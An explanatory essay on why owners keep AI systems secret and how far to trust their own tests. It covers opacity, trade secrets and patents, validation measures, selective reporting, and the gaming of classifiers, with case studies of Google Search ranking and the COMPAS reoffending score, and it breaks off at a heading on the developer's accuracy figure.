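# Proprietary AI systems: why developers keep them secret, and how far to trust their own accounts and tests of them

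## Why AI systems are kept secret, and what a developer's own test can show

A proprietary AI system is one whose owner controls access to its model, code or data and does not publish them in full. Many of the AI systems that most affect people's lives are proprietary, including web search engines, the scores that some American courts consult on whether a defendant will reoffend, software that interprets mixed DNA samples, hospital sepsis alarms, and the large language models behind chatbots. The owner usually writes the public description of the system and runs many of the tests that produce its accuracy figures. Buyers, courts, regulators and the public must decide how far to trust these accounts, given that the owner benefits from good results.

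Whether a firm keeps its AI system secret doesn't determine how well it tests the system. But secrecy often prevents outsiders from checking a test in the usual way, by running it again.

### Three sources of opacity

Secrecy is only one reason a machine-learning system can be opaque. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished deliberate concealment by the owner from two other causes. People may lack the technical skill to read the code, even when it is published. The model may also be too complex for anyone to follow, including specialists, because the training process sets its internal values and no person wrote the resulting rule.

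Disclosure removes only the opacity caused by deliberate secrecy. It helps with lack of skill only if someone with the skill examines the material on the public's behalf, and it does little about complexity, since an expert with every file may still be unable to explain why the model gave one patient a high score. The law professors Price and Rai (2021), in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, classify the sources of opacity a little differently. They leave out lack of skill because they are writing about specialists, but they add "non-intuitiveness", where experts can see the rule but cannot make sense of it. They point out that secrecy is the only source that results solely from a choice, and they think it is the one that policy can most easily change.

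Secrecy also makes the other kinds of opacity worse. Price and Rai imagine a model that accurately predicts how patients will respond to a drug, relying partly on what they eat for breakfast. The link may be an accident of the data. It may reflect social class, if some groups both eat differently and take their pills more regularly. Or the food may affect the drug directly, as grapefruit does with more than 85 drugs. Specialists could begin to rule out explanations if they had the training data, but not if they had only the prediction.

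One response is that opacity hardly matters if the system works. This view has often been accepted in medicine. Aspirin was on sale from the start of the twentieth century, but scientists discovered how it acts only in 1971 (Price 2015, *Black-Box Medicine*). Price and Rai reply that knowing which inputs drive a model helps to predict whether it will keep working on people unlike those in its training data. The first argument is still persuasive, but it makes trust in a system depend entirely on the tests, and so on whoever runs them.

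### Reasons for secrecy

Developers guard some parts of a system more closely than others. Price and Rai list five things a firm may want to hide: the source code of the learning algorithm, its parameters, the training data, the training process and the finished model. The source code usually gives the least advantage, and some prominent firms give away versions of theirs.

The most obvious commercial reason for secrecy is that rivals would copy whatever a developer disclosed. Well-labelled training data are expensive to collect, and a competitor who obtained them, or the finished model, would avoid that expense. Even a model offered only as an online service can sometimes be copied. Price and Rai describe an experiment in which researchers queried a fairly simple model that reported its confidence in each answer, then trained their own model on a few thousand pairs of queries and replies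 and produced a close copy. Commentators doubted at the time that this would work on more complex models, but AI laboratories now worry a good deal about distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Copying hurts the firm that paid for the work, but it is less clear whether it hurts the public. The economist Heidi Williams, whose work Price and Rai cite, found that openly published data from the Human Genome Project led to more later research and products than parallel data that the company Celera protected by secrecy and contract.

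Users who know how a system works might also game it by changing what it measures about them to get a better result, without changing what the measure is meant to represent. Websites do this to search engines. In medicine, some researchers fear that care providers could slightly alter patient data so that the software returns a wrong diagnosis with a higher insurance payment. Price and Rai suspect that a dishonest provider would find simpler ways to cheat, but they concede that their case for openness may not apply where gaming is a leading problem.

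Attackers are a different worry because they want the system to fail or do harm, whereas a gamer only wants a good score. Someone with a model's parameters can calculate which small changes to an image will make the model err, and can retrain a chatbot to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. This is a strong argument for guarding the parameters, but a weaker one for withholding a general description of how the system works. Even if a system is secret, attackers can learn a good deal about it by querying it.

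Developers may have obligations to the people their data describe and to the companies that own the data. Price warns that investigators can often identify people even from anonymised health records, and US health privacy law restricts what a developer may do with such records. Price describes the records of IMS Health, one of the largest collectors of health data, as strictly proprietary and extremely expensive, and a developer who licensed data on those terms could hardly republish them. But neither privacy nor licensing requires total secrecy. Price and Rai point to a Yale project through which drug companies share clinical trial data. It reviews each proposal for scientific merit and forbids using the data commercially or in lawsuits. An AI developer could share its data with qualified researchers on similar terms.

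All these reasons concern the model, the code or the data, and they give a firm much less cause to withhold its test results. A table showing how often the model was right or wrong does not let anyone rebuild the model or identify a patient, though a detailed list of failures could help an attacker. A firm that publishes its good results and withholds the bad ones therefore needs some other justification.

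### Trade secrets and patents

Trade secret protection is fairly easy to get in the United States. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that Price counted in force in 47 states, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner does not have to register anything, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. The law forbids an employee to steal the training data, but it allows a rival to reach the same result independently or to reverse engineer it from a lawfully obtained product. The value of the protection therefore depends on how hard it is to do either, and both can be very hard for a complex model running on its owner's servers. Price and Rai doubt that weakening trade secret law would open such systems up, since developers could respond by guarding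 them more closely.

A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish a description good enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. In return, the inventor may stop others from making, using or selling it for twenty years from the date of application. This exchange appeals to a developer only if the patent is likely to survive in court, and two Supreme Court rulings made that doubtful for much of AI. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the patent covered giving a patient a certain drug, measuring the level of its breakdown product in the body, and using set thresholds to judge whether the dose was too high or too low. The Court held that this amounted to a law of nature, which nobody can patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that merely adding a computer does not make an abstract idea patentable.

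Since *Alice*, courts ask whether a patent is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea, and if so, whether it adds an inventive concept. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*. According to a law firm's note, Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025), the judges rejected patents on using generic machine-learning techniques in a particular setting without a specific method for improving those techniques. Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) quotes their remark that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology". However, a standard kind of model that a hospital trains on its own records would seem to be ineligible, and diagnostic software must also satisfy *Mayo*.

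For a developer in that position, publishing the invention gives it away for nothing. Price treats secrecy as the key alternative and offers the testing company Myriad Genetics as an example. While Myriad held patents connected with two genes that affect the risk of breast cancer, it built a large private database of gene variants and what they mean for patients. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent isolated DNA, but Myriad kept the database secret and continued to benefit from it. About 3% of Myriad's samples contained variants of unknown significance, compared with roughly 20% to 30% for its competitors. This gave doctors good reason to keep sending samples to Myriad, which made the database even larger.

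It is unclear how much of today's secrecy the patent rulings explain. Price and Rai observe that applications for machine-learning patents kept rising after *Alice*, including in health care, and they cite a study that found the effect of *Mayo* milder than many commentators had claimed. The patent office has also become more welcoming. Its memorandum to examiners, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), revised their manual after an internal appeal decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, overturned an eligibility rejection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* interprets the change to mean that specific improvements to the architecture or performance of AI systems are now firmly eligible. But courts do not have to follow the manual, and the Supreme Court has shown little interest in revisiting patent eligibility. On 16 November 2026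 it declined two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

Congress could change the rules by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would remove every exception that judges have added to the statute, according to Crane's *PERA* (2026). C4IP (2026), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents, told senators that the present rules lead researchers and investors to abandon promising inventions. The full Senate Judiciary Committee heard witnesses for and against reform in July 2026. Meanwhile, lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* link companies' growing use of trade secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees to the shortage of other protection for AI.

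Even a generous patent law would probably leave much hidden. Patents do not cover mere collections of data, which are often the most valuable part of an AI system. The patent office could in theory make applicants deposit their training data and trained models in a public archive, as it does with some biological materials. Price and Rai recommend this, though they admit that the politics would be tricky.

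### What a validation study measures

A validation study can show outsiders how often a model is right, even if they cannot inspect how it works. The study compares the model's outputs with the correct answers on cases where the testers know them. Internal validation uses cases from the same source as the training data. Typically the developer holds back part of the data during training and tests the model on that part. External validation uses data from other places, times or populations. A model trained on patients at one prosperous cancer centre may do well on other patients there but poorly on patients elsewhere in the same city.

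A validation is independent when the people who run it neither built the system nor depend on its developer, whatever data they use. A developer can carry out an external validation, and an independent team can carry out an internal one, so the words "external validation" in a brochure don't show who did the work.

Price wants algorithms tested independently because a developer has strong financial incentives not to disprove its own algorithm once it is on the market, and because it brings to the test whatever errors or biases it brought to the design. Concern for reputation and the threat of lawsuits counter those incentives, but not reliably. Price's example is the drug company Merck, which for years failed to disclose risks of its painkiller Vioxx. By one estimate, an additional 88,000 to 140,000 Americans developed serious heart disease as a result. Price proposes that other firms check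 an algorithm with different computational methods, because agreement between their results would be hard to attribute to the quirks of one dataset.

The same article's claim that secrecy makes "method validation impossible" seems too strong. A tester who is allowed to run a system on cases with known answers can score it without seeing its code or data, but will struggle to find out why it fails. The owner can also refuse to allow the test.

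An example that Price and Rai use to explain machine learning can also illustrate the usual measures of a model's performance. It involves 100,000 lung X-rays, of which radiologists have labelled 5,000 as showing cancer. Suppose a model scores each image and flags those above some threshold, and that it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 cancers and, by mistake, 9,500 of the 95,000 healthy lungs. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 4,000 out of 13,500, or about 30%.

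If the same model is used in a screening programme where only 500 people in 100,000 have cancer, and its error rates stay the same, it flags 400 people with cancer and 9,950 people without it. Its sensitivity is still 80%, but its positive predictive value drops to about 4%, meaning nearly all its alarms are false.

A third common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two cancer patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one patient and one healthy person, so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or on how rare the disease is, which makes it convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how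 many false alarms a hospital ward will get.

### What the tester chooses

Whoever runs a study chooses the sample, the outcome that counts as true, the threshold, the comparison and which results to publish. Each of these choices can change the headline figure, even if nobody makes up any data.

The sample affects positive predictive value, as the X-ray example showed, and it can change the other measures too. Any model will score better on a test set of large tumours and perfectly healthy lungs than on one full of the doubtful cases that doctors would want help with.

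Whoever tests a system must also decide what counts as the correct answer. Price and Rai report work by the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer on knee X-rays, in which machine learning predicted patients' own pain scores substantially better than radiologists did. The finding suggests that standard readings miss something, particularly in non-white patients. A study that treated the radiologist's reading as correct would have counted the model as wrong wherever it detected something the radiologist had missed. A test can also measure an outcome accurately when that outcome is not the one that matters. WAVE, a system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), predicts when hospital patients' vital signs will become unstable so that nurses can step in. Spells of instability became much shorter once a hospital used it, but critics objected that this may not by itself mean much for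 patients' health.

Raising a model's threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases. Raising the threshold on the X-ray model until it flags only 3,000 cancers and 1,900 healthy lungs increases its positive predictive value from 30% to 61% but lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 60%. The model itself hasn't changed, so either set of figures could describe it, and a sales leaflet could include whichever figure looks better.

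How much better a system looks depends on what it is compared with. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to any team that could beat its film recommendation algorithm by 10%. The winners beat it by 10.06% after three years. But Price notes that Netflix's own algorithm was only 10% better than a trivial one, which predicted that each user would give a film its average rating. The winning entry was roughly 19% better than the trivial method. Both figures are accurate, but a reader cannot interpret either without knowing the baseline. A developer of medical software can similarly choose to compare it with an experienced doctor or with no help at all.

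### What selective reporting does to the evidence

The effect of choosing which results to publish is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a good system passes a certain test 90% of the time and a bad one passes 10% of the time. The firm runs the test once, intending to publish the result either way, and the system passes. A pass is nine times as likely if the system is good than if it is bad, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is 9. Readers multiply their prior odds by this ratio. Someone who began at even odds should now put the odds that the system is good at 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

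If the firm runs five independent tests and publishes only a pass, a good system will almost certainly produce one. A bad system fails each test with probability 0.9, so it fails all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and passes at least one with probability 0.41. The likelihood ratio is now 1/0.41, or about 2.4, and the same reader should end with about 71% confidence that the system is good.

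| Tests the firm may run | Chance that a good system yields a pass | Chance that a bad system yields a pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

If a firm attempts a test twenty times and publishes only a pass, that pass provides almost no evidence about the system, even though the test is just as sound and the reported result is real.

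Much of the loss comes from the results the firm leaves out. A reader who saw all five could multiply the odds in the system's favour by 9 for each pass and divide them by 9 for each failure. Four passes and one failure would multiply the odds by 729, while one pass and four failures would divide them by 729. A reader who sees only one published pass can't tell which of these records the system has.

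The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but real tests often are not. A model that fails on a set of X-rays at one threshold will probably fail on the same X-rays at another, so five related attempts have a smaller effect than the table suggests. But five is a modest number of attempts, since three samples, two definitions of the outcome, three thresholds and two comparisons already allow 36 different results.

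Selective publication also makes honest firms' results less convincing. Suppose readers think it equally likely that a firm ran one test and would have published any result, or that it ran five and would have published only a pass. A published pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, which raises even odds to 79%, compared with 90% if readers knew the firm had run one test and would have published any result. An honest firm loses those eleven percentage points because readers can't distinguish it from a selective one.

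A developer's study can still be right. The developer knows the system best, usually holds the data, and may be the only party willing to pay for a test. Price argues for outside validation but accepts that foundations and academics can do only a limited amount of it, and he judged in 2015 that the FDA lacked the expertise and resources to replicate companies' results. The discount in the table is for selective publication, so it should also apply to an independent team that published only its most striking findings.

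A developer can restore the full value of its evidence by preregistering the study, which means publicly recording the sample, outcome, threshold, comparison and number of tests before anyone has seen a result. If the plan names one test and the developer reports it whatever the result, the likelihood ratio is 9 again. Publishing every result has the same effect without a prior plan, provided readers can confirm that nothing is missing. Neither practice makes up for an easy test, which needs to be replaced with a harder one. If a bad system would pass 60% of the time instead of 10%, one fully reported pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

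## Google Search: secrecy to stop websites gaming the ranking

Google advises website owners on how to appear in its search results, but it doesn't publish the formula that ranks their pages. The usual argument for this secrecy is that site owners would game a published formula. A high position brings visitors and advertising income, and an industry, search engine optimisation (SEO), sells ways to reach one. Google scores pages using more than a hundred signals, or measurements, such as the number of other pages that link to a page. If site owners knew the signals and their weights, they could raise their scores without improving their pages, and Google could no longer use the signals to identify the pages people find useful. On this argument, the ranking works only because it is secret, so the secrecy benefits users as well as Google.

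Google's history lends the argument some support. Google took links from other pages as a sign of quality, and advertisers responded with content farms, huge sites of useless articles written only to appear in search results and show ads. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search quality, described the problem in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Another engineer, HJ Kim, recalled in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Both documents are trial exhibits containing notes of calls between Google's side and an expert witness. The farms flourished even though the formula was secret, and Google fought them by setting up a page-quality team and developing new signals.

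### The price of faking a signal

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the gaming argument into a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) people according to their features. "Contestant" has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant makes the change when the gain exceeds the cost:

f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′)

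Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it will accept any loss smaller than 2 to get there. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct answers for people's original features. It therefore needs the rule that will do best after everyone has reacted, which may not be the one that best fits past data. For example, a school might notice that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it announced that it would admit pupils on that basis, parents could buy lots of books and leave them unread.

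The same reasoning applies to a search engine. Suppose it scores each page from 0 to 10 on how closely the wording matches common searches (the phrase score) and on how many respected sites link to it (the link score). Every useful page has 7 on both scores and every useless page has 3, so before page owners react, a cut-off of 5 on either score separates them perfectly. Raising the phrase score costs 0.1 a point, because the owner only has to edit text. Raising the link score costs 0.8 a point, because the owner has to persuade or pay other sites.

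| Published rule | Points a useless page must add | Cost | Does the owner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase score of at least 5 | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Link score of at least 5 | 2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Link score of at least 6 | 3 | 2.4 | No |
| The two scores add up to at least 10 | 4 | 0.4 | Yes, by editing text |

No cut-off can make the phrase score work, because even a perfect 10 costs only 0.7. The link score works, even in public, once the search engine raises the cut-off to 6. This doesn't harm useful pages that score 7. But if some useful pages scored only 5, their owners would have to spend 0.8 to keep their place, with no benefit to readers.

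Now suppose the search engine keeps its rule secret, and a site owner thinks there is a probability p that the rule is a cut-off of 5 on the phrase score. The expected gain from editing the text is 2p, so the edit, which costs 0.2, is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%. Spending 1.6 on links is worthwhile only if the owner is more than 80% sure that the rule is a cut-off of 5 on the link score. Secrecy therefore gives little protection to signals that are cheap to fake, because owners will fake them on a hunch, and more protection to signals that are fairly expensive to fake.

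Jury can sometimes do well without secrecy. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal public rule when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a move is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one, or zero if that is negative. Books fit this description, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding a rule that is merely better than those close to it. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method classified more accurately than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and their estimate of spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

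They call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. But they accept that analysis may show secrecy is necessary in some cases.

### When disclosure would do harm

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that blanket claims about gaming are "over-blown". They develop the point in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), where they say that a disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to judge. The disclosure must concern features that people can change to their advantage. The change must be worth the effort and expense. It must also improve the result without making the person or page more deserving of it.

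The last condition matters a good deal for search. As smartphones spread, Google told site owners that it would favour mobile-friendly pages in searches from phones, and it gave them a tool for making pages load faster. Cofone and Strandburg don't count following this advice as gaming, because it improved the page as well as its ranking. They also don't count using inside knowledge to correct a system's mistake, as a woman might by removing signs of her sex from a CV that biased software would mark down. But fake clicks on a search result meet all four conditions if the search engine rewards clicks and can't detect the fakes.

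Their second argument is that those who say secrecy is needed to prevent gaming may have other reasons for wanting it. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different interests and knows more about what it is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and those who design or use decision-making systems as its agents. An agent that has spent too little on accuracy, or has ignored errors that fall on people with little influence, will want to hide this and can cite gaming or trade secrets as its reason for secrecy. The claim may also be sincere, and outsiders cannot easily tell.

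Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a test that begins with the system's error profile, meaning how often it wrongly grants and wrongly refuses a benefit, overall and for different social groups. They want owners of socially important systems to publish this routinely, since error rates give little help to either gamers or competitors. What happens next depends on the profile:

- If both kinds of error are rare for every group, there is little reason to suspect the design. Gaming is usually hard too. A charity that looks for commitment by asking for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week has little to fear from publishing the rule, whereas ten hours in total would be easy to fake and would also be a poor guide to commitment.
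- If both kinds of error are common, the presumption favours wide disclosure. The system probably contains little innovation worth protecting, and someone who games it may simply be correcting one of its many mistakes.
- Between these extremes, the owner should have to justify any marked imbalance between the two kinds of error or between groups. If it can't, regulators or courts should require it to disclose more.

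The profile can also show that an owner's excuse for secrecy is inconsistent. Gaming produces undeserved benefits, so an owner who already tolerates many undeserved benefits is less believable when it cites gaming as a reason not to disclose.

Disclosure can differ by audience. The public could receive error rates, a general description and facts about the training data, while only independent auditors, an expert agency or a court under a protective order would see the code and the details that could be used to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg warn that these intermediaries have their own interests, and that it matters who pays the auditors. They also concede that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best society can get.

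Their reasoning may apply less well to a search engine. Their private-sector examples come from fields such as employment, housing and credit, where the law already imposes duties towards the people affected, and it is less obvious that Google ranks pages as an agent of the public. Their argument about poor systems also seems weaker on the web. A job applicant normally sends one application, but a content farm can add thousands of pages, so gaming could make a bad ranking far worse.

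Google does, however, have something close to an error profile. About 16,000 human raters judge results for samples of queries, and their ratings produce a quality measure called the information satisfaction score, according to the trade article *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*. Publishing those scores for different kinds of query would not reveal any ranking signals. Readers would need the scale explained, since Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from the index would change the score by only about half a point.

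### What Google said about clicks

In 2019 Gary Illyes, who worked on search at Google, took questions from SEO specialists on Reddit. One asked whether RankBrain, a machine-learning part of the ranking, used signals such as click-through rate or dwell time (how long a visitor stays on a page before returning to the results). Illyes replied that such theories were "generally made up crap". Google's public guide to its ranking systems did not mention Navboost, its main click-based system.

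Four years later, Nayak gave a different account under oath. The US government and a group of states had sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and he testified for Google on 18 October 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), he explained that Google first looks up the words of a query in its index, which lists the pages containing each word, and retrieves tens of thousands of pages. A set of signals, including Navboost, then narrows these to several hundred, and machine-learning systems rescore the remaining pages.

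Navboost dates from about 2005. Nayak confirmed that it stores users' clicks on past queries over 13 months, down from 18 months until 2017. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, describing it as "just a big table" that records how many clicks each page received for each query.

Engineers differ on how important clicks are to the ranking. Nayak said that Navboost was "by no means the only factor" and that many pages have no clicks for it to use. Kim listed clicks as one of three fundamental signals of a page's relevance, alongside its links and its text. Kevin Lacker, who worked on search quality from 2005 to 2009, wrote in an online forum that by 2007 click data was "arguably the single most important component" of the algorithm, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Ex-Googler Forum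 Statements On Google Navboost*. These accounts are compatible, because clicks could be the most important signal without being the only one. Lacker was also not under oath and was recalling a much older system. But an internal Google presentation that came out in the case described a steady rise in reliance on clicks over the previous decade.

Illyes's answer is hard to reconcile with this evidence. Kim defined the click signal as how long users stayed on a linked page before going back to the results, which is dwell time. For years, Google trained RankBrain on 13 months of click and query data, so the answer is hard to defend even as a narrow one about RankBrain. Readers who took Illyes to mean that clicks and dwell time didn't affect rankings were misled.

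Google did have a good reason for secrecy. Nayak told the expert witness that clicks are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to users' experience, and the internal presentation warned that ranking purely by what people want to click would promote clickbait and push down official pages. This justifies hiding how Google counts clicks and filters out fake ones, but not denying that clicks matter, and it may not even require hiding the general design. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) records that on the morning of Nayak's testimony both sides expected to need no closed session, and that after lunch the government's lawyer thanked Google's team for helping to keep the cross-examination in open court. Google was evidently prepared to let the public hear that Navboost existed, how old it was and how much data it used.

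The trial also showed how much of the evidence about search quality comes from Google itself. Before reducing Navboost's data from 18 months to 13, Google had human evaluators compare the two versions side by side. It also ran live experiments that mixed results from both versions into a single list and recorded which ones users clicked. These are sensible tests, but Google designed them, ran them and interpreted the results. Google's public summary of the trial, *Key takeaways from the Search trial* (Mulholland, 2023), credited the company's success to "innovation and quality".

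### The leak of May 2024

In May 2024 two SEO specialists, Rand Fishkin and Michael King, publicised internal Google documentation that had become public by accident. It named thousands of data fields used in search. TechBullion's examples include "goodClicks", for visits where the user stayed on the page, "badClicks", for quick returns to the results, and "lastLongestClicks", for the final long visit of a search session. Google accepted that the documents were genuine, but warned against drawing conclusions from information that was out of context, outdated or incomplete.

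The warning was reasonable, because the name of a field doesn't show whether Google still uses it, or whether it affects the ranking or only an experiment. Kim noted in 2025 that the documents also lack the curves and thresholds that turn raw measurements into scores. But only Google could supply the missing context, and the field names related to clicks match what its own engineers have described.

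Site owners paid attention to the disclosures. The SEO blog Hobo Web describes months spent combing through the trial record and the leak for "SEO gold". Site owners now know that Google measures long and short clicks, and the worked example above suggests that even this could encourage crude tricks. If Google published its raters' scores from before and after the disclosures, they would help to show whether search results became worse.

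### What Google must share with competitors

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's explanation that user-interaction data includes which link a user clicks on, how long they hover over it and how quickly they come back. The court called this data the raw material that Google uses to improve its search services. The 13 months of such data in Google's Navboost system are equivalent to more than 17 years of data at Microsoft's Bing.

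Before the ruling, Google's engineers had objected to sharing this kind of data. Kim argued that competitors who saw queries, clicks and web addresses could easily work out the main components of Google's score. The measure of page quality would be especially easy to work out because it changes little from one query to the next. Competitors could also copy the threshold at which Google shows a box offering help to people who search about suicide, without repeating the work of setting it. Nayak thought that even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would let a competitor approximate certain signals.

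In these two calls, the objection to sharing was that rivals would copy Google's work, which is a trade secret argument. Gaming by websites is a different danger. A court can largely avoid it by giving the data to competing search engines but not to site owners, much as Cofone and Strandburg recommend, though a recipient could still leak it. Nayak's estimate slightly weakens the case for secrecy, since SEO firms can collect hundreds of queries and results themselves, but a firm that can approximate a signal may not have found an easy way to fake it.

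The copying argument has some force for signals that engineers spent years tuning, but less for clicks, which users supply as they search. Cofone and Strandburg observe that when a firm gathers data as a by-product of its other activities, competitors may find the data prohibitively expensive to match even though the firm paid little for it. In such cases, the usual justification for secrecy, that it rewards investment, applies to less of what the firm hides.

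Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states have asked for a ban on payments for default status on phones. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

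The parties are still arguing in the trial court about what the order requires. In October 2026, Google complained that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond what Mehta had envisaged, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. But the two sides agreed to ask the appeals court for priority, with oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

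## COMPAS: a secret reoffending score and studies by its own designers

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant or offender is to commit another crime. Courts, jails and probation departments in several American states have used it. Its developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, treats the scoring method as a trade secret, so its stated concern is copying, whereas Google's was gaming. Gaming would be a weak reason for secrecy here because defendants can't change their age or arrest record, although they could lie about their job or drug use.

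### What Northpointe disclosed

Staff use the person's criminal file and an interview to fill in a 137-item questionnaire. COMPAS then gives scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including general and violent reoffending, and separately assesses needs such as housing and drug treatment. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores compare a person with a reference group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

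Northpointe has published the general form of its calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent reoffending, which amounts to this:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales that each combine several questionnaire items. Northpointe disclosed which items belong to each subscale, but not how it combines them or the weights. A defendant can therefore learn that being young raises the score, but not whether being 20 raises it more than being out of work does.

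### The Loomis ruling

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart that put him at high risk on all three of its scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

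Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016. Justice Bradley wrote for the majority that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could verify the 21 questions and answers about his record, and could argue that the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

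Being able to check the answers only partly meets Loomis's objection. He could confirm that he had 12 previous arrests, but he couldn't find out how much they added to his score. The secrecy also left the two sides disagreeing about how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis believed that being male raised the score directly, while the state said that COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court didn't settle the question, but still concluded that using gender makes the scores more accurate.

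The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain what other factors support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give the following warnings:

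- The tool's proprietary status has served as a reason to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need regular monitoring as populations change.
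- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to be careful with the score, but no guidance on how far to discount it. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeals court would find that distinction hard to enforce if a judge simply says that the other factors were enough. Justice Abrahamson thought the court's lack of understanding was a significant problem, since neither side's lawyers could answer many of its questions about how COMPAS works. Northpointe had asked to file a brief, but the court refused, which Abrahamson called a mistake. The brief would have been another account by the developer, but the court was already relying on Northpointe's publications.

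The company's own report of the case, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The subtitle is accurate, but a reader who saw only that would miss how narrow the approval was. The article itself quotes the condition that courts observe the limits and cautions. Loomis never obtained the formula. Defendants have fought harder over access to source code in cases involving DNA software.

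### The developer's accuracy figure

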